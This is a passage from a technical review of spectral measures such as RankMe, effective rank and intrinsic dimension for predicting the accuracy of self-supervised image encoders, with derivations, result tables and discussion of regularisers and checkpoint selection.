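NESum is significant on all six data sets, and RankMe on only two. Arputharaj and colleagues write in their discussion that Self-Cluster is also significant on all six, but their own table shows that it is not significant on EuroSAT. Among the 209 networks trained with labels, NESum is significantly positive only on Food-101 and Flowers-102 and significantly negative on EuroSAT, while Self-Cluster is not significant on any data set. The paper's explanation is that many self-supervised losses push features apart to prevent collapse, so the degree of spread shows how well the training worked, whereas the usual loss for training with labels includes no such push.

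Dividing RankMe by d helps when comparing self-supervised networks, although it hurt within architectures. The makeup of the group probably explains this. It ranges from DINOv3 transformers with 384 features, trained on images from a collection of about 1.7 billion web images, to VICReg ResNets with up to 4,096 features, trained on ImageNet's million or so images. The wide networks in this group are often older and trained on less data, so raw RankMe ranks them too high.

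NESum's record deserves some caution for the same reason. The thirty-two networks come from a handful of research projects, so they provide few independent comparisons, and NESum may partly be separating recent projects from older ones. The group also isn't purely self-supervised, since the names of at least three networks mark them as fine-tuned on ImageNet, which normally involves labels.

Arputharaj and colleagues left α-ReQ out of their main group comparisons because it depends heavily on the fitting range. In their appendix, however, steeper spectra correlated with lower accuracy among self-supervised networks on CIFAR-100 (−0.62), ImageNet (−0.70) and Places-365 (−0.71). This is consistent with flatter spectra being better. It is also consistent with the α-ReQ criterion that exponents near 1 are best, if most of the networks' exponents are above 1, because flatter spectra then have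 exponents closer to 1.

The two large comparisons give conflicting results for NESum. Tsitsulin and colleagues found that it predicted the ImageNet accuracy of networks trained with labels, on both the training and validation images. For the same kind of network and data set, Arputharaj and colleagues found a coefficient of 0.08 with the least-squares probe and 0.43 with the nearest-neighbour probe. The studies used different sets of networks, but the gap between 0.08 and 0.43 comes from the probe alone.

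### Correlations that depend on the probe

With the least-squares probe, the condition number correlates with accuracy on four of the six data sets over all 260 networks, and on EuroSAT it does better than RankMe. With the nearest-neighbour probe, only one of these four correlations remains significant, at 0.33 on EuroSAT. Flowers-102 gains a weak correlation of 0.19, and the other four coefficients are within 0.05 of zero.

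Arputharaj and colleagues attribute the earlier success to the solver. The formula for the weights inverts XᵀX, whose condition number, without the penalty, is the square of X's. The condition number therefore directly affects the least-squares solution but not a nearest-neighbour probe, which solves no equations.

This doesn't explain why a high condition number, which should make the solution less reliable, went with higher accuracy. The tiny penalty may explain it. Every feature vector has length 1, so the eigenvalues of XᵀX add up to the number of training images. With CIFAR-100's 50,000 training images and 1,000 features, they average 50, while the penalty is 0.001. The probe can therefore amplify directions with almost no variance and use the information in them, even though these directions hardly affect distances between neighbours. A network that stores useful information in such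 directions would have a high condition number and do well only with the least-squares probe.

How well Self-Cluster tracks accuracy depends even more on the probe. For vision transformers, none of its six correlations with least-squares accuracy is significant, but its correlations with nearest-neighbour accuracy all lie between −0.94 and −0.84. Some transformers trained with labels have a Self-Cluster value near 1, which a large average feature vector alone can cause. A linear probe can ignore a direction that all images share, so features that look almost completely collapsed by this measure can still give good accuracy.

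### Intrinsic dimension: local and curved

Intrinsic dimension is the only measure in the study with a significant correlation for both probes on all six data sets. Arputharaj and colleagues estimate it from the distances to each image's two nearest neighbours, a method that Facco and colleagues introduced in 2017 and Ansuini and colleagues applied to neural networks in 2019.

The method starts from the fact that the volume of a ball in D dimensions grows as the D-th power of its radius. Take an image whose nearest neighbour lies at distance r₁ and whose second nearest lies at r₂. If the points around it are spread evenly, the nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of radius r₂. The chance that it lies within r₂/μ of the centre is the ratio of the two volumes, so for any μ above 1,

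P(r₂/r₁ > μ) = μ^(−D).

Differentiating gives the probability density Dμ^(−D−1). For N images with ratios μ₁ to μ_N, the logarithm of the likelihood is N ln D − (D + 1) Σ ln μᵢ, which is largest at

D = N / Σ ln μᵢ.

If the second neighbour is typically 10% further away than the first, the logarithms average about 0.1 and the estimate is about 10; at 5%, the estimate is about 20. The density only has to be even between each point and its second neighbour, so the estimate works on curved surfaces and on point clouds whose density varies. It is somewhat too low when the true dimension is above 20.

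High accuracy goes with low intrinsic dimension, but also, at least in some groups, with high effective rank. The two do not conflict, because effective rank measures how many straight directions the whole cloud needs, while intrinsic dimension measures how many ways there are to move from a point while staying on the surface. Suppose that a network's features depend on a single angle θ and consist of

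cos θ, sin θ, cos 2θ, sin 2θ, …, cos 50θ, sin 50θ.

If the angles are spread evenly around the circle, these 100 features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, so every rank measure gives exactly 100. Yet the features trace a single closed curve, whose intrinsic dimension is 1. This suits a linear probe because there is little variation to learn, and the curve bends through so many directions that a flat boundary can separate many different sets of arcs. Random noise in 100 dimensions has the same effective rank but an intrinsic dimension of 100.

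Larger networks might have both lower intrinsic dimension and higher accuracy, so Arputharaj and colleagues repeated the analysis controlling for parameter count. The correlation weakened from −0.60 to −0.43 on CIFAR-100 and from −0.37 to −0.21 on Food-101, but stayed significant on every data set except Places-365, where it was −0.02. They did not run this check on RankMe, though the comparison by width suggests RankMe would do worse.

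Intrinsic dimension doesn't work in every case either. Among ResNets it is significant only on ImageNet and Flowers-102. Among self-supervised networks it fails on EuroSAT, where the nearest-neighbour probe even gives a significant coefficient of 0.52, although the predicted sign was negative. It works best on data sets whose classes are kinds of objects. Arputharaj and colleagues tested only image classification.

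### Brain scans, satellite images, speech and graphs

*Masked and Predictive Self-Supervised Pretraining for Brain MRI* (Ergün, Chandarana and colleagues, 2026) compares four encoders trained on 58,781 brain scans. All four have the same architecture and 768 features, so width cannot affect the comparison. Two are masked autoencoders, one with an extra loss for fine detail. The other two are versions of JEPA, the approach behind I-JEPA, and one adds a VICReg-style term that spreads the features over more directions.

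The JEPA encoder with the added term kept the highest effective rank through most of its layers, as one would expect. Its diagnoses were not the best, however. The usual score for such a test, the AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy person. For telling Alzheimer's patients from healthy people with a frozen encoder, in one large collection of scans, the AUCs were:

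- 0.922 for the masked autoencoder with the detail loss
- 0.914 for the plain masked autoencoder
- 0.709 for JEPA with the spreading term
- 0.680 for plain JEPA

The plain masked autoencoder beat the high-rank JEPA encoder in all seven frozen tests, which also covered mild cognitive impairment, tumour grade and autism. The higher-rank of the two JEPA encoders did better in five of the seven. This fits RankMe's original restriction to comparing models trained by the same method, although it rests on a single pair of encoders. Ergün and colleagues computed the ranks from only 300 scans per task, so no value could exceed 299. They also averaged over each scan's patches before computing the ranks, while their classifier used the patches separately.

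Rege Cambrin, Rossi and Varile (2026), in *Far from the Crowd*, report a more favourable result for satellite images. They gave easy images more weight early in training, measuring difficulty either by how poorly an image compresses or by how far its location is from the others in the data set. With both measures, a contrastive network and a masked autoencoder reached a higher effective rank, and generally higher accuracy, than with ordinary training. Smaller differences in rank did not match differences in performance. In the contrastive network, the compression version ended with the highest rank, but the two versions performed about equally well. With the masked autoencoder, ordinary training nearly matched the two versions on one land-cover task by the end, although its effective rank on another set of satellite images stayed lower.

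Speech adds the problem that each recording produces a sequence of vectors. *Towards Automatic Assessment of Self-Supervised Speech Models using Rank* (2024) examines whether rank can replace tests such as speech recognition and speaker identification, both within one layer and across layers. *Towards Early Prediction of Self-Supervised Speech Model Performance* (2025) reports that RankMe-t, a version of RankMe for sequences, had correlated well with performance in earlier work. It points out that nobody had compared RankMe-t with the training loss, and that summing the vectors of each recording probably loses information. Summing discards the order of the sounds, which matters much more for recognising words than for recognising a voice.

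The most erratic results come from graphs. Tsitsulin and colleagues used DeepWalk, a simple method that learns a vector for each node of a network, on nine graphs of citations, jointly purchased products and similar images. They made the data worse by deleting links, then compared each measure with the accuracy of classifying the nodes. RankMe's average correlation with accuracy was 0.45 when they deleted links at random, but −0.47 when they kept the graph in one piece. Between the same two conditions, NESum's correlation went from 0.49 to −0.71 and α-ReQ's from −0.50 to 0.48.

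Some of the correlations behind these averages are nearly perfect, in both directions. For a graph that links similar handwritten digits, RankMe's coefficient was 1.00 with random deletion and −0.96 when the graph stayed connected. Coherence was the most consistent measure, averaging 0.95 and 0.99. It cannot be computed from the eigenspectrum because it depends on the singular vectors of the feature matrix, which show how strongly individual nodes dominate the main directions.

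## Training networks to have a flatter spectrum

A strong correlation between spectrum and accuracy does not show that a flatter spectrum makes features better. A more direct test is to change the spectrum, either by adding a term to the training loss or by rescaling a trained network's features, and then measure accuracy.

### Covariance penalties

VICReg adds two terms to the loss that makes views agree. For embeddings with d coordinates and covariance matrix C, they are, apart from their weights,

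variance term = (1/d) Σ max(0, 1 − √(Cᵢᵢ + 0.0001)),

covariance term = (1/d) Σ Cᵢⱼ², over all pairs with i ≠ j.

The variance term sets in when a coordinate's standard deviation falls below about 1. To see what the covariance term does to the eigenvalues, suppose every variance is exactly 1. The eigenvalues then add up to d, and their squares add up to the sum of all squared entries of C, so

Σ Cᵢⱼ² (i ≠ j) = Σ λᵢ² − d = Σ (λᵢ − 1)².

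The penalty is therefore proportional to the total squared distance of the eigenvalues from 1. For example, two coordinates with a correlation of 0.8 have eigenvalues 1.8 and 0.2, and the squared off-diagonal entries and the squared distances from 1 both sum to 1.28. By the same algebra, the participation ratio equals d / (1 + covariance term), so lowering the penalty is equivalent to raising the participation ratio.

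The second sum in the Barlow Twins loss works in much the same way. When the two views agree closely, the matrix of correlations between them is nearly the ordinary correlation matrix, and pushing it towards the identity flattens the spectrum.

These penalties act on the embedding, however, and the representation can keep a steep spectrum. In *Exploring the Gap between Collapsed & Whitened Features in Self-Supervised Learning*, He and Ozay (2022) trained a ResNet-18 with Barlow Twins on CIFAR-10. After 100 epochs, about 120 of the embedding's 1,024 eigenvalues were within a factor of ten of the largest, while the representation's eigenvalues fell off much faster.

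They explain the difference with a model of a linear network, in which each eigenvalue at a given layer is a weighted geometric mean of the corresponding eigenvalues at an earlier and a later layer. If the spectrum decays as 1/i two layers before the end of the encoder and is flat at the projector's output, the representation's decay exponent is 1/3 with a one-layer projector and 5/7 with a five-layer one. Deeper projectors also went with steeper representation spectra in their experiments.

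Some methods whiten the embeddings exactly before comparing the views. *An Investigation into Whitening Loss for Self-supervised Learning* (Weng, Huang and colleagues, 2022) shows that this does not make the embeddings that enter the whitening step white. Whitening can flatten the spectrum of any full-rank embedding, so the loss requires only full rank. *Modulate Your Spectrum in Self-Supervised Learning* proposes other transformations that also avoid collapse, and proves that one of them drives the eigenvalues towards equality during training.

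### Entropy regularisation

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *VNE*, put spectral entropy directly into the loss:

task loss − w·S, with S = −Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ.

Here the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of (1/N)ZᵀZ for unit-length feature vectors, so they add up to 1. A positive weight w flattens the spectrum, and a negative one steepens it. The term S in the loss is the logarithm of the effective rank, computed without centring the features.

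Kim and colleagues compared this entropy term with a squared penalty on the distance between the matrix and a multiple of the identity. They added each to the loss of a ResNet-18 trained with labels. With the squared penalty, 447 of the 512 output units were dead on CIFAR-10, 365 on STL-10 and 325 on CIFAR-100. With the entropy term, at most two were dead on any dataset.

Part of the reason may be that a squared penalty has a very small slope along a direction that has already collapsed. If s is the standard deviation along a direction and c is the target variance, the penalty is (s² − c)² and its slope is 4s(s² − c), which approaches zero as s does. The slope of the entropy term also approaches zero, but more slowly, by a factor of ln s. VICReg's variance term avoids the problem for individual coordinates because it uses the standard deviation, so its slope stays close to −1 until s nears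 0.01.

### SIGReg

SIGReg, the regulariser in LeJEPA, has a more ambitious target. It pushes the whole distribution of embeddings towards an isotropic Gaussian, which Balestriero and LeCun argue is the best choice when the later tasks are unknown. In each training step, the program projects a batch of n embeddings zⱼ onto random unit vectors a. For each a it computes the empirical characteristic function, an average of waves that determines the distribution of the projected values:

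φ(t) = (1/n) Σ exp(i·t·aᵀzⱼ), where i is the imaginary unit.

For a standard normal distribution this function equals e^(−t²/2). The penalty is the squared difference, weighted by a function w(t) and added up over all t:

∫ w(t) |φ(t) − e^(−t²/2)|² dt,

averaged over the random vectors. If the projections onto every possible a are standard normal, the variance is 1 in every direction and all the eigenvalues are 1.

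In practice the penalty is less strict. A random vector mixes all the principal axes, so large and small eigenvalues partly cancel out in the variance of the projections. Das and Chaudhari work this out for Gaussian embeddings with d dimensions, of which only r have any variance. If the non-zero eigenvalues all equal d/r, the variance of the projections averages 1 and differs between random vectors with a standard deviation of

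√(2(d − r) / (r(d + 2))).

With d = 64 and r = 48, this is 0.10. In a batch of 256 images, sampling noise alone makes a measured variance fluctuate by √(2/256), or 0.09, so the missing quarter of the dimensions is hard to detect. A larger batch helps, but more random vectors do not, since neither number depends on how many are used.

Das and Chaudhari then used gradient descent to search for low-rank batches with a small SIGReg penalty. Every batch that spanned only 48 of the 64 dimensions passed SIGReg's statistical test for an isotropic Gaussian, as did 90% of those that spanned only 32. With 1,024 images per batch, the test rejected the 48-dimensional batches. In real LeJEPA training, the participation ratio of the embeddings stayed far below the embedding dimension d throughout.

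### Preventing collapse

A regulariser is most clearly justified when the network would otherwise collapse. A constant output makes the views agree perfectly, but VICReg's variance term then adds 0.99 per coordinate to the loss before weighting, so the constant output no longer minimises the loss. In the two-output experiment by Hua and colleagues, fixing the variances more than doubled accuracy. Balestriero and LeCun used SIGReg to train over 60 architectures, the largest with 1.8 billion parameters, without the teacher networks and blocked gradients that other methods use to prevent collapse.

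In *Three Necessary Principles for Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning*, Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and Stathaki (2026) switched the parts of the loss on and off one at a time. They trained a small vision transformer on STL-10 with five random seeds per setting. The agreement loss was either the squared distance between two views or a contrastive loss, and some runs also predicted hidden parts of the image, as I-JEPA does. The table gives linear-probe accuracy and the effective rank of the 256-dimensional embeddings, computed from eigenvalues.

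| Agreement loss | Prediction | Regulariser | Effective rank | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared distance | no | none | 20.0 | 17.3% |
| Squared distance | yes | none | 164.5 | 38.7% |
| Squared distance | yes | SIGReg | 9.4 | 49.2% |
| None | no | SIGReg | 7.3 | 21.2% |
| Contrastive | yes | none | 167.7 | 51.6% |
| Contrastive | yes | SIGReg | 87.5 | 55.0% |
| Contrastive | yes | VICReg terms | 248.4 | 51.1% |

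SIGReg raised accuracy in both comparisons with prediction, by 10.5 points with the squared distance and by 3.4 with the contrastive loss. The contrastive loss also offers some protection, but less in small batches. With 128 images per batch instead of 512, adding SIGReg raised accuracy by 8.6 points.

The ranks are harder to explain. The run with squared distance, prediction and SIGReg settled at an effective rank of 9.4, although SIGReg's target has rank 256. Giakoumoglou and colleagues suggest that the squared-distance loss pulled the views together more strongly than SIGReg, with its small weight, could push the embeddings apart. That cannot be the whole explanation, because SIGReg on its own reached only 7.3. The blind spot that Das and Chaudhari describe does not explain it either, because at rank 9 in 256 dimensions, the variance of the projections differs between random vectors by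 about 0.46, far more than the sampling noise of 0.06 in a batch of 512.

The paper's text describes the same run without SIGReg as collapsed to a low rank, but its table lists a rank of 164.5. If the table is right, SIGReg improved accuracy while lowering the rank in both comparisons, so the gain did not come from flatter embeddings.

### Going beyond collapse

Once a network has avoided collapse, the evidence that flattening its spectrum further helps is mixed. In the table above, VICReg's terms brought the effective rank to 97% of its maximum, but accuracy was half a point lower than with no regulariser. Giakoumoglou and colleagues attribute this to a conflict between the covariance term and the prediction task, which creates the correlations that the term removes.

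He and Ozay found that accuracy was highest between collapse and whitening. They trained Barlow Twins networks on CIFAR-10 with projectors of one to five layers and a range of weights on the decorrelation term. NESum, the stable rank of the centred representation, varied from roughly 10 to 30 out of a possible 512. For every projector depth, accuracy rose with NESum and then fell. They saw the same pattern on STL-10.

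Changing the decorrelation weight changes what the network learns as well as its spectrum, so He and Ozay also altered the spectrum after training. Their method, PostMan-Pat, has four steps:

1. Scale every coordinate of the representation to mean 0 and variance 1.
2. Compute the covariance matrix from unlabelled images and find its principal axes.
3. Leave the leading eigenvalues alone, and from about the tenth onwards rescale the axes so that the eigenvalues follow a power law with a chosen exponent α.
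4. Train a linear probe on the rescaled features, with a penalty on its weights.

A probe without a penalty could undo the rescaling, but one with a penalty relies less on directions that the method has shrunk.

He and Ozay expected the best exponent α to depend on the number of labels, n. In kernel regression without label noise, if the target's variance along direction i falls as i^(−b), the error falls as n^(−(b−1)/α). With b = 2, the error falls as 1/n for α = 1 and as 1/√n for α = 2. A steeper spectrum therefore gives a higher error when there are enough labels. It can still give a lower error with few labels, because the formula gives only the rate at which the error falls, not its starting level.

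On CIFAR-10 the results fitted this prediction. With five labelled images per class, accuracy rose steadily as α increased to 3, by up to 4 points for Barlow Twins, and dropped sharply for small α. With more labels, a large α reduced accuracy, though a well-chosen α always did at least as well as the ordinary probe. Garrido and colleagues cite this work as evidence that whitening helps when labels are scarce, which is the reverse of the CIFAR-10 result. The method brought little improvement for networks trained with labels.

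The next table shows ImageNet accuracy for an ordinary linear probe, followed by accuracy after rescaling. SwAV is a self-supervised method based on clustering.

| Encoder | 0.3% of labels | 1% of labels | 10% of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 34.2 → 35.9 | 48.1 → 50.9 | 61.0 → 62.5 |
| SwAV | 36.5 → 39.3 | 53.8 → 55.9 | 68.2 → 68.5 |
| Barlow Twins | 39.9 → 42.3 | 55.0 → 56.2 | 63.2 → 67.3 |

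The largest gain, 4.1 points for Barlow Twins, is largely due to a weak baseline, since a two-layer linear classifier reached 66.3% on the same features. For a vision transformer, the gain shrank from 1.2 points with 0.3% of the labels to 0.1 points with 10%. On three other data sets, using all their labels, rescaling added between 0.3 and 1.5 points. He and Ozay tuned α on labelled validation images, so these gains show that the spectrum affects how well a penalised probe performs, but not that a flatter or steeper spectrum is better in general.

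Flattening the representation itself has also helped. *Whitening Consistently Improves Self-Supervised Learning* reports that adding a whitening layer at the end of the encoder raised linear-probe accuracy by 0.5 to 3% and nearest-neighbour accuracy by 1 to 5% on CIFAR-10, STL-10 and Tiny-ImageNet.

Kim and colleagues changed the sign of their entropy term to either flatten or steepen the spectrum, and the better choice depended on the task. In meta-learning, where a network must learn new classes from one or five examples each, flattening improved all six algorithms by 0.8 to 3.7 points, while steepening made them worse, in one case by 18 points. In domain generalisation, where the test images come from a setting absent from the training images, steepening improved the standard method on all four data sets by 1.0 to 5.2 points, while flattening lowered accuracy on three of them. Kim and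 colleagues suggest that a network with fewer directions has less room for features that merely happen to correlate with the labels in the training settings.

The meta-learning result seems to contradict He and Ozay, who found that steeper spectra work better with five examples per class. But adding an entropy term during training changes which features the network learns, whereas rescaling only changes how much a probe relies on features already learned. It might be best to train a network to learn many features and then use only the strongest when labels are few.

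For self-supervised learning, Kim and colleagues combined the entropy term with a simple agreement loss. After fine-tuning with 1% of ImageNet's labels, their network reached 55.8%, compared with 55.0% for Barlow Twins and 54.8% for VICReg. With 10% of the labels, it fell slightly behind both, at 69.1% compared with 69.7% and 69.5%. In object detection, it scored 41.2, compared with 39.2 for Barlow Twins. These results compare whole training methods, so the entropy term may not account for all of the gains.

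Das and Chaudhari come closer to isolating the effect of a stricter target. They replaced SIGReg with penalties that separately control the lengths of the embeddings, their directions, and the independence of the two, which raised accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes from 78.92% to 79.98%. Dropping the independence penalty raised it to 81.00%. Without that penalty, the target is no longer an isotropic Gaussian, and ambiguous images can have shorter embeddings. The further gain isn't evidence for an uneven spectrum, though, because the relaxed target's spectrum is still almost flat. They prove that if the lengths and directions match their targets, every eigenvalue (without centring) lies within 2/√d of 1, or 0.125 for their 256 dimensions.

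With a large vision transformer, a later version of the regulariser reached 77.2% accuracy on the full ImageNet, compared with 75.6% for LeJEPA. Results on other data sets were mixed, with accuracy rising from 57.3% to 66.3% on car photographs but falling from 91.2% to 86.2% on flowers.

### When the loss fixes the measure

A rank measure loses most of its usefulness for choosing between networks if their training loss already maximises it. For embeddings with unit variances, reducing VICReg's covariance term from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the participation ratio from 91% to 99% of d, but raises RankMe only from about 98.8% to 99.9%. This increase in RankMe is about as large as the error from estimating it on 25,600 images in 2,048 dimensions. RankMe has then saturated, and good and bad runs all score close to the maximum.

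Saturation affects some measures more than others. In the LeJEPA runs in *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder* (Kakati, 2026), RankMe on the embeddings stayed near its maximum even as probes on the representation became less accurate at recovering the known factors behind each synthetic image. Das and Chaudhari, by contrast, found participation ratios well below d. The experiments differ, but the participation ratio is also more sensitive than RankMe when the spectrum is nearly flat. It may therefore separate networks that RankMe cannot, although nobody has shown that these differences predict accuracy.

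Full-rank embeddings can also be degenerate. Garrido and colleagues found some networks with such embeddings among their own runs, where they were exceptions to the correlation between RankMe and accuracy. A loss that weights decorrelation too heavily can produce these embeddings, because it rewards any variation that spreads across the embedding dimensions, whether or not it reflects the content of the image.

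Measuring the representation instead of the embedding avoids some of the saturation, because the loss controls the representation's spectrum only indirectly. In He and Ozay's Barlow Twins runs, the representation's NESum still varied by a factor of about three. But accuracy peaked at an intermediate value, so the network with the highest NESum was too white.

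## Following a single training run

A team training one large network saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, and must decide whether to continue, stop or go back to an earlier checkpoint. The training loss is a poor guide for this decision, so effective rank could serve as a warning or a stopping rule.

### Falls towards collapse

Effective rank can reveal a collapse during training if measured on held-out data. *The JEPA Paradox in Language* (2026) compares I-JEPA with T-JEPA, a counterpart for text. On held-out data, T-JEPA's effective rank settled near 4.66, spiked at step 9,340 and then fell to 1.57. On the training data it rose to around 500, which looks like progress. These values are so far apart that they may be on different scales, but they moved in opposite directions. The held-out loss also rose sharply at step 9,340, so it would have revealed the problem too.

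Collapse can also set in slowly. *Rethinking Positive Pairs in Contrastive Learning* (2024) describes a SimCLR network trained for 20,000 epochs on 12,000 photographs of ten dog breeds. After about 3,000 epochs, its singular values shrank and its nearest-neighbour accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell. The paper treats this as dimensional collapse, although every rank measure stays the same if all the singular values shrink by the same factor.

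Rank does not detect failures in which the features still vary but carry no useful information. *UWM-JEPA* (2026) therefore counts a run as failed if its effective rank is below 2 or if a linear probe explains less than 5% of the variance in held-out targets. Among the models it compares, a recurrent network failed mainly through low rank, while a plain multilayer network had a reasonable rank but a probe score near zero.

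Other label-free signals can also conflict with rank. *Arti-JEPA* (2026) adapts a video network to MRI scans of people speaking. In the second half of one run, effective rank rose from 33 to 68, but the average absolute cosine between the features of different clips also rose, from a low of 0.39 to 0.63, which would suggest that the features were becoming more alike. Both can happen at once because the rank is computed from centred features and the cosine from uncentred ones, so a growing mean vector raises the cosine without changing the rank.

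### Stopping at the highest rank

Thilak and colleagues found that keeping the checkpoint with the highest effective rank fails as a stopping rule for I-JEPA. In their runs, rank rose early in training and then fell quickly, and accuracy peaked far from the highest rank. They suggest that some of the early variation comes from arbitrary input features that do not help with the training task. LiDAR, which discounts such variation, started much lower and rose steadily, more in line with accuracy.

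The early peak may not occur in every I-JEPA run. *Exploring Structural Degradation in Dense Representations for Self-supervised Learning* (Dai, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared RankMe with nearest-neighbour accuracy on ImageNet and found a Kendall's τ of 0.90 for I-JEPA and 0.79 on average over five methods. However, the study evaluated a checkpoint only every ten epochs of a long run, so a short early peak would have had little effect on the coefficient.

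Accuracy usually rises during training, so a high correlation between a measure and accuracy within a single run is weak evidence. The harder test is whether the measure detects when the network gets worse.

Han and Qu (2026) ran such a test on financial data in *FinRegimeBench*. Their encoders summarise 30-day windows of market prices, and the task is to group the windows into market regimes such as calm and stress. They scored the groups with the adjusted Rand index, which is about 0 for chance agreement with the labels and 1 for perfect agreement. They trained variants of VICReg, SimCLR, Barlow Twins and BYOL (a method with a student and a teacher network) for much longer than usual.

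| Encoder | Epoch of best score | Epoch of highest rank | Fall in rank by the end | Fall in score by the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VICReg-TN | 100 | 200 | 4.3% | 0.128 |
| SimCLR+VC | 200 | 200 | 1.0% | 0.022 |
| BT+VH (Barlow Twins) | 400 | 1,200 | 0.1% | 0.054 |
| VICReg-Hard | 200 | 500 | 0.0% | 0.028 |
| BYOL | 800 | 1,400 | 0.0% | 0.058 |

All five scores fell, but in three runs the rank ended within 0.1% of its peak, so there was almost no drop in rank for a stopping rule to use. Han and Qu tried stopping at the first checkpoint whose rank was below 99% of the highest so far, but this did not consistently improve on the last epoch. They conclude that rank can filter out collapsed networks but is of limited use for choosing a checkpoint. The smaller falls in score may be due to chance, since each encoder had only one run and the best of many noisy scores is nearly always higher than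 the last.

### A test with known answers

Kakati generated images from known factors because, with natural images, nobody knows what an encoder should have learned by a given checkpoint. Each image imitates the trace of a particle in a four-layer detector. Three factors determine it, the particle's energy and two shape coordinates that set where the intensity peaks across the layers and how broad the peak is. The two training views of an image share all three factors and differ only in the random points drawn from the intensity profile, so the training objective never requires the encoder to discard any factor.

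Kakati trained small vision transformers with 96 features on these images, using LeJEPA with its SIGReg penalty. At each checkpoint, Kakati fitted ridge regressions on 4,000 images to predict the three factors from the frozen features, then scored them on 2,000 other images. Readability is the average share of the factors' variance that the regressions explained, so 1 is perfect.

A run counts as declining if its readability ends at least 0.07 below its peak. Kakati dates the onset of a decline to the earliest checkpoint past the peak where at least a fifth of the eventual loss in readability has already happened. Kakati chose this rule after looking at most of the runs, so hindsight may have influenced it, but applied it unchanged to 16 later runs.

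In nine of the ten runs with default settings, readability abruptly dropped by 0.14 to 0.28 and never returned to its peak. Meanwhile, the training loss kept falling and RankMe rose.

Kakati then compared eleven label-free signals in 25 declining runs and ten runs that did not decline. In the table, "better" means a signal ranked the declining runs above the others at every checkpoint after the onset. The last column shows how many of the 26 declines the signal flagged within ten epochs of the onset.

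| Signal | Rating of declining runs | Declines flagged in time |
|---|---|---|
| Training loss | mixed | 4 |
| SIGReg penalty | better | 9 |
| Feature standard deviation | better | 4 |
| RankMe | better | 6 |
| NESum | better | 4 |
| LiDAR | better | 3 |
| Self-Cluster | better | 2 |
| Diffusion spectral entropy | better | 2 |
| Intrinsic dimension | better | 9 |
| Condition number | mixed | 5 |
| α-ReQ | worse | 9 |

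Eight of the eleven signals thus looked better in the declining runs than in the others. Part of the difference may come from the mix of settings, because 19 of the 25 declining runs used the default shape distribution, compared with four of the other ten. The result for the SIGReg penalty also depends on which epoch in the runs without a decline is compared with the onset of decline in the others.

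α-ReQ was the only signal that consistently rated the declining runs worse, because their exponents were further from 1. That isn't much support for its criterion, since the typical exponents for both groups lay between 4.7 and 6.4, far from the supposed ideal.

The alarm counts come from three standard methods for detecting a change in a series. One of them, CUSUM, adds up changes beyond the expected size and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. Kakati set the thresholds using separate runs that did not decline and had a different shape distribution. The table shows each signal's best result over all methods and variants, chosen after the fact, so a user who has to choose in advance would probably do worse. At its best count of nine, intrinsic dimension also raised false alarms in six or seven of 13 runs without a decline, and the SIGReg penalty did so in two.

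The signals were no better for choosing a checkpoint after training. In all 28 declining runs available for this comparison, the checkpoints with the highest RankMe and the lowest loss came at or after the onset of the decline. Choosing by LiDAR gave a checkpoint before the onset in only one run. With each of these three criteria, the chosen checkpoint's readability was a median of 0.21 below that of the best checkpoint, the same as for the last checkpoint. Choosing by α-ReQ tended to give early checkpoints, which were only slightly worse than the best in declining runs. In runs without a decline, they were a median of 0.029 below the best, whereas the last checkpoint was almost as good as the best.

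### How rank can rise while content fades

In 55 of 56 declines across all of Kakati's experiments, readability fell along almost the same combination of the three factors. A closer analysis of 13 runs separated the factors into three combinations. Two kept a correlation above 0.98 with the features, and only the third's correlation fell.

Losing one faint direction has little effect on effective rank, so a change in the large directions can easily outweigh it. Suppose the features have singular values of 10, 1, 1 and 1, and a probe uses the last direction to read the third combination. If the largest value falls to 5 and the last to 0.1, RankMe rises from 2.21 to 2.36 because the spectrum is more even, although one of the three faint directions has nearly vanished.

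Something similar happened in Kakati's runs. RankMe does not centre the features, and their mean vector was the largest direction in the spectrum. The mean's share of the spectrum fell during the decline, which raised RankMe. This can't be the whole explanation, because the rank still rose in 11 of the 13 runs after Kakati subtracted the mean.

A mistake by Kakati provided a clearer example. LiDAR normally compares groups of views made in the same way as the training views, but Kakati first computed it on groups that shared only the energy. The largest direction in the spectrum then followed energy. As energy became harder to read from the representation, that direction weakened and the spectrum evened out. This raised LiDAR, so a loss of information looked like an improvement.

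With CUSUM and thresholds that allowed for the usual changes during training, this accidental version flagged 23 to 25 of the 26 declines in time, with at most one false alarm. But building the groups requires knowing the factors and varying one while holding another fixed, which is impossible in ordinary training.

### Checks and limits of the test

The features might still have contained the lost information in a form that ridge regression cannot recover. Kakati therefore tried two nonlinear probes, one of them a small neural network with two hidden layers. Both showed the decline, and in 12 of the 13 runs neither beat ridge regression at the final checkpoint. Another probe might still recover the factors, so the test shows that they became harder to recover, not that they disappeared.

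Ten masked autoencoders trained on the same images for the same number of epochs all reached their highest readability at the end of training, so the images alone do not cause the decline. LeJEPA runs also stayed near their peak when the two views had related but not identical shapes. Kakati suggests that easily learned features may have suppressed a weaker one, but does not establish the cause.

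The results come from one image generator and small encoders. Training also used a reduced recipe, with two views per image instead of the recommended ten and a lower weight on SIGReg. At the recommended weight, three of ten runs declined instead of nine. Kakati could not test contrastive training, because a network with SimCLR's loss learned nothing from these images. The experiment shows that rank and most other label-free signals can improve while an encoder gets worse, but not how often this happens with natural images.

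### When patch features get worse

Large networks trained on photographs do show a related decline on dense tasks, which need an answer for every part of an image. In segmentation, for example, a classifier uses the features of individual patches to assign each pixel to a class such as road or sky. The usual score, mIoU, is the overlap between predicted and true regions as a percentage of their combined area, averaged over classes.

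*DINOv3* (2025) describes the problem in a network with 7 billion parameters. Accuracy on ImageNet kept improving throughout training, but segmentation got worse after about 200,000 steps and eventually fell below its early level. Patch representations that had resembled only those of relevant neighbours came to resemble those of unrelated parts of the image. Dai and colleagues found declines in all sixteen methods they tested, on four segmentation data sets. A DINO network trained and tested on the same data set also lost 4.0 points, so overfitting to the training images was not the reason.

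They propose a label-free measure, the dense representation structure estimator, which combines separability and dimensionality:

estimator = M_inter − M_intra + λ · M_dim.

To compute it, one first sorts the patch features into clusters, which stand in for the unknown classes. The terms are:

- M_inter is the average distance from a patch to the nearest centre of another cluster.
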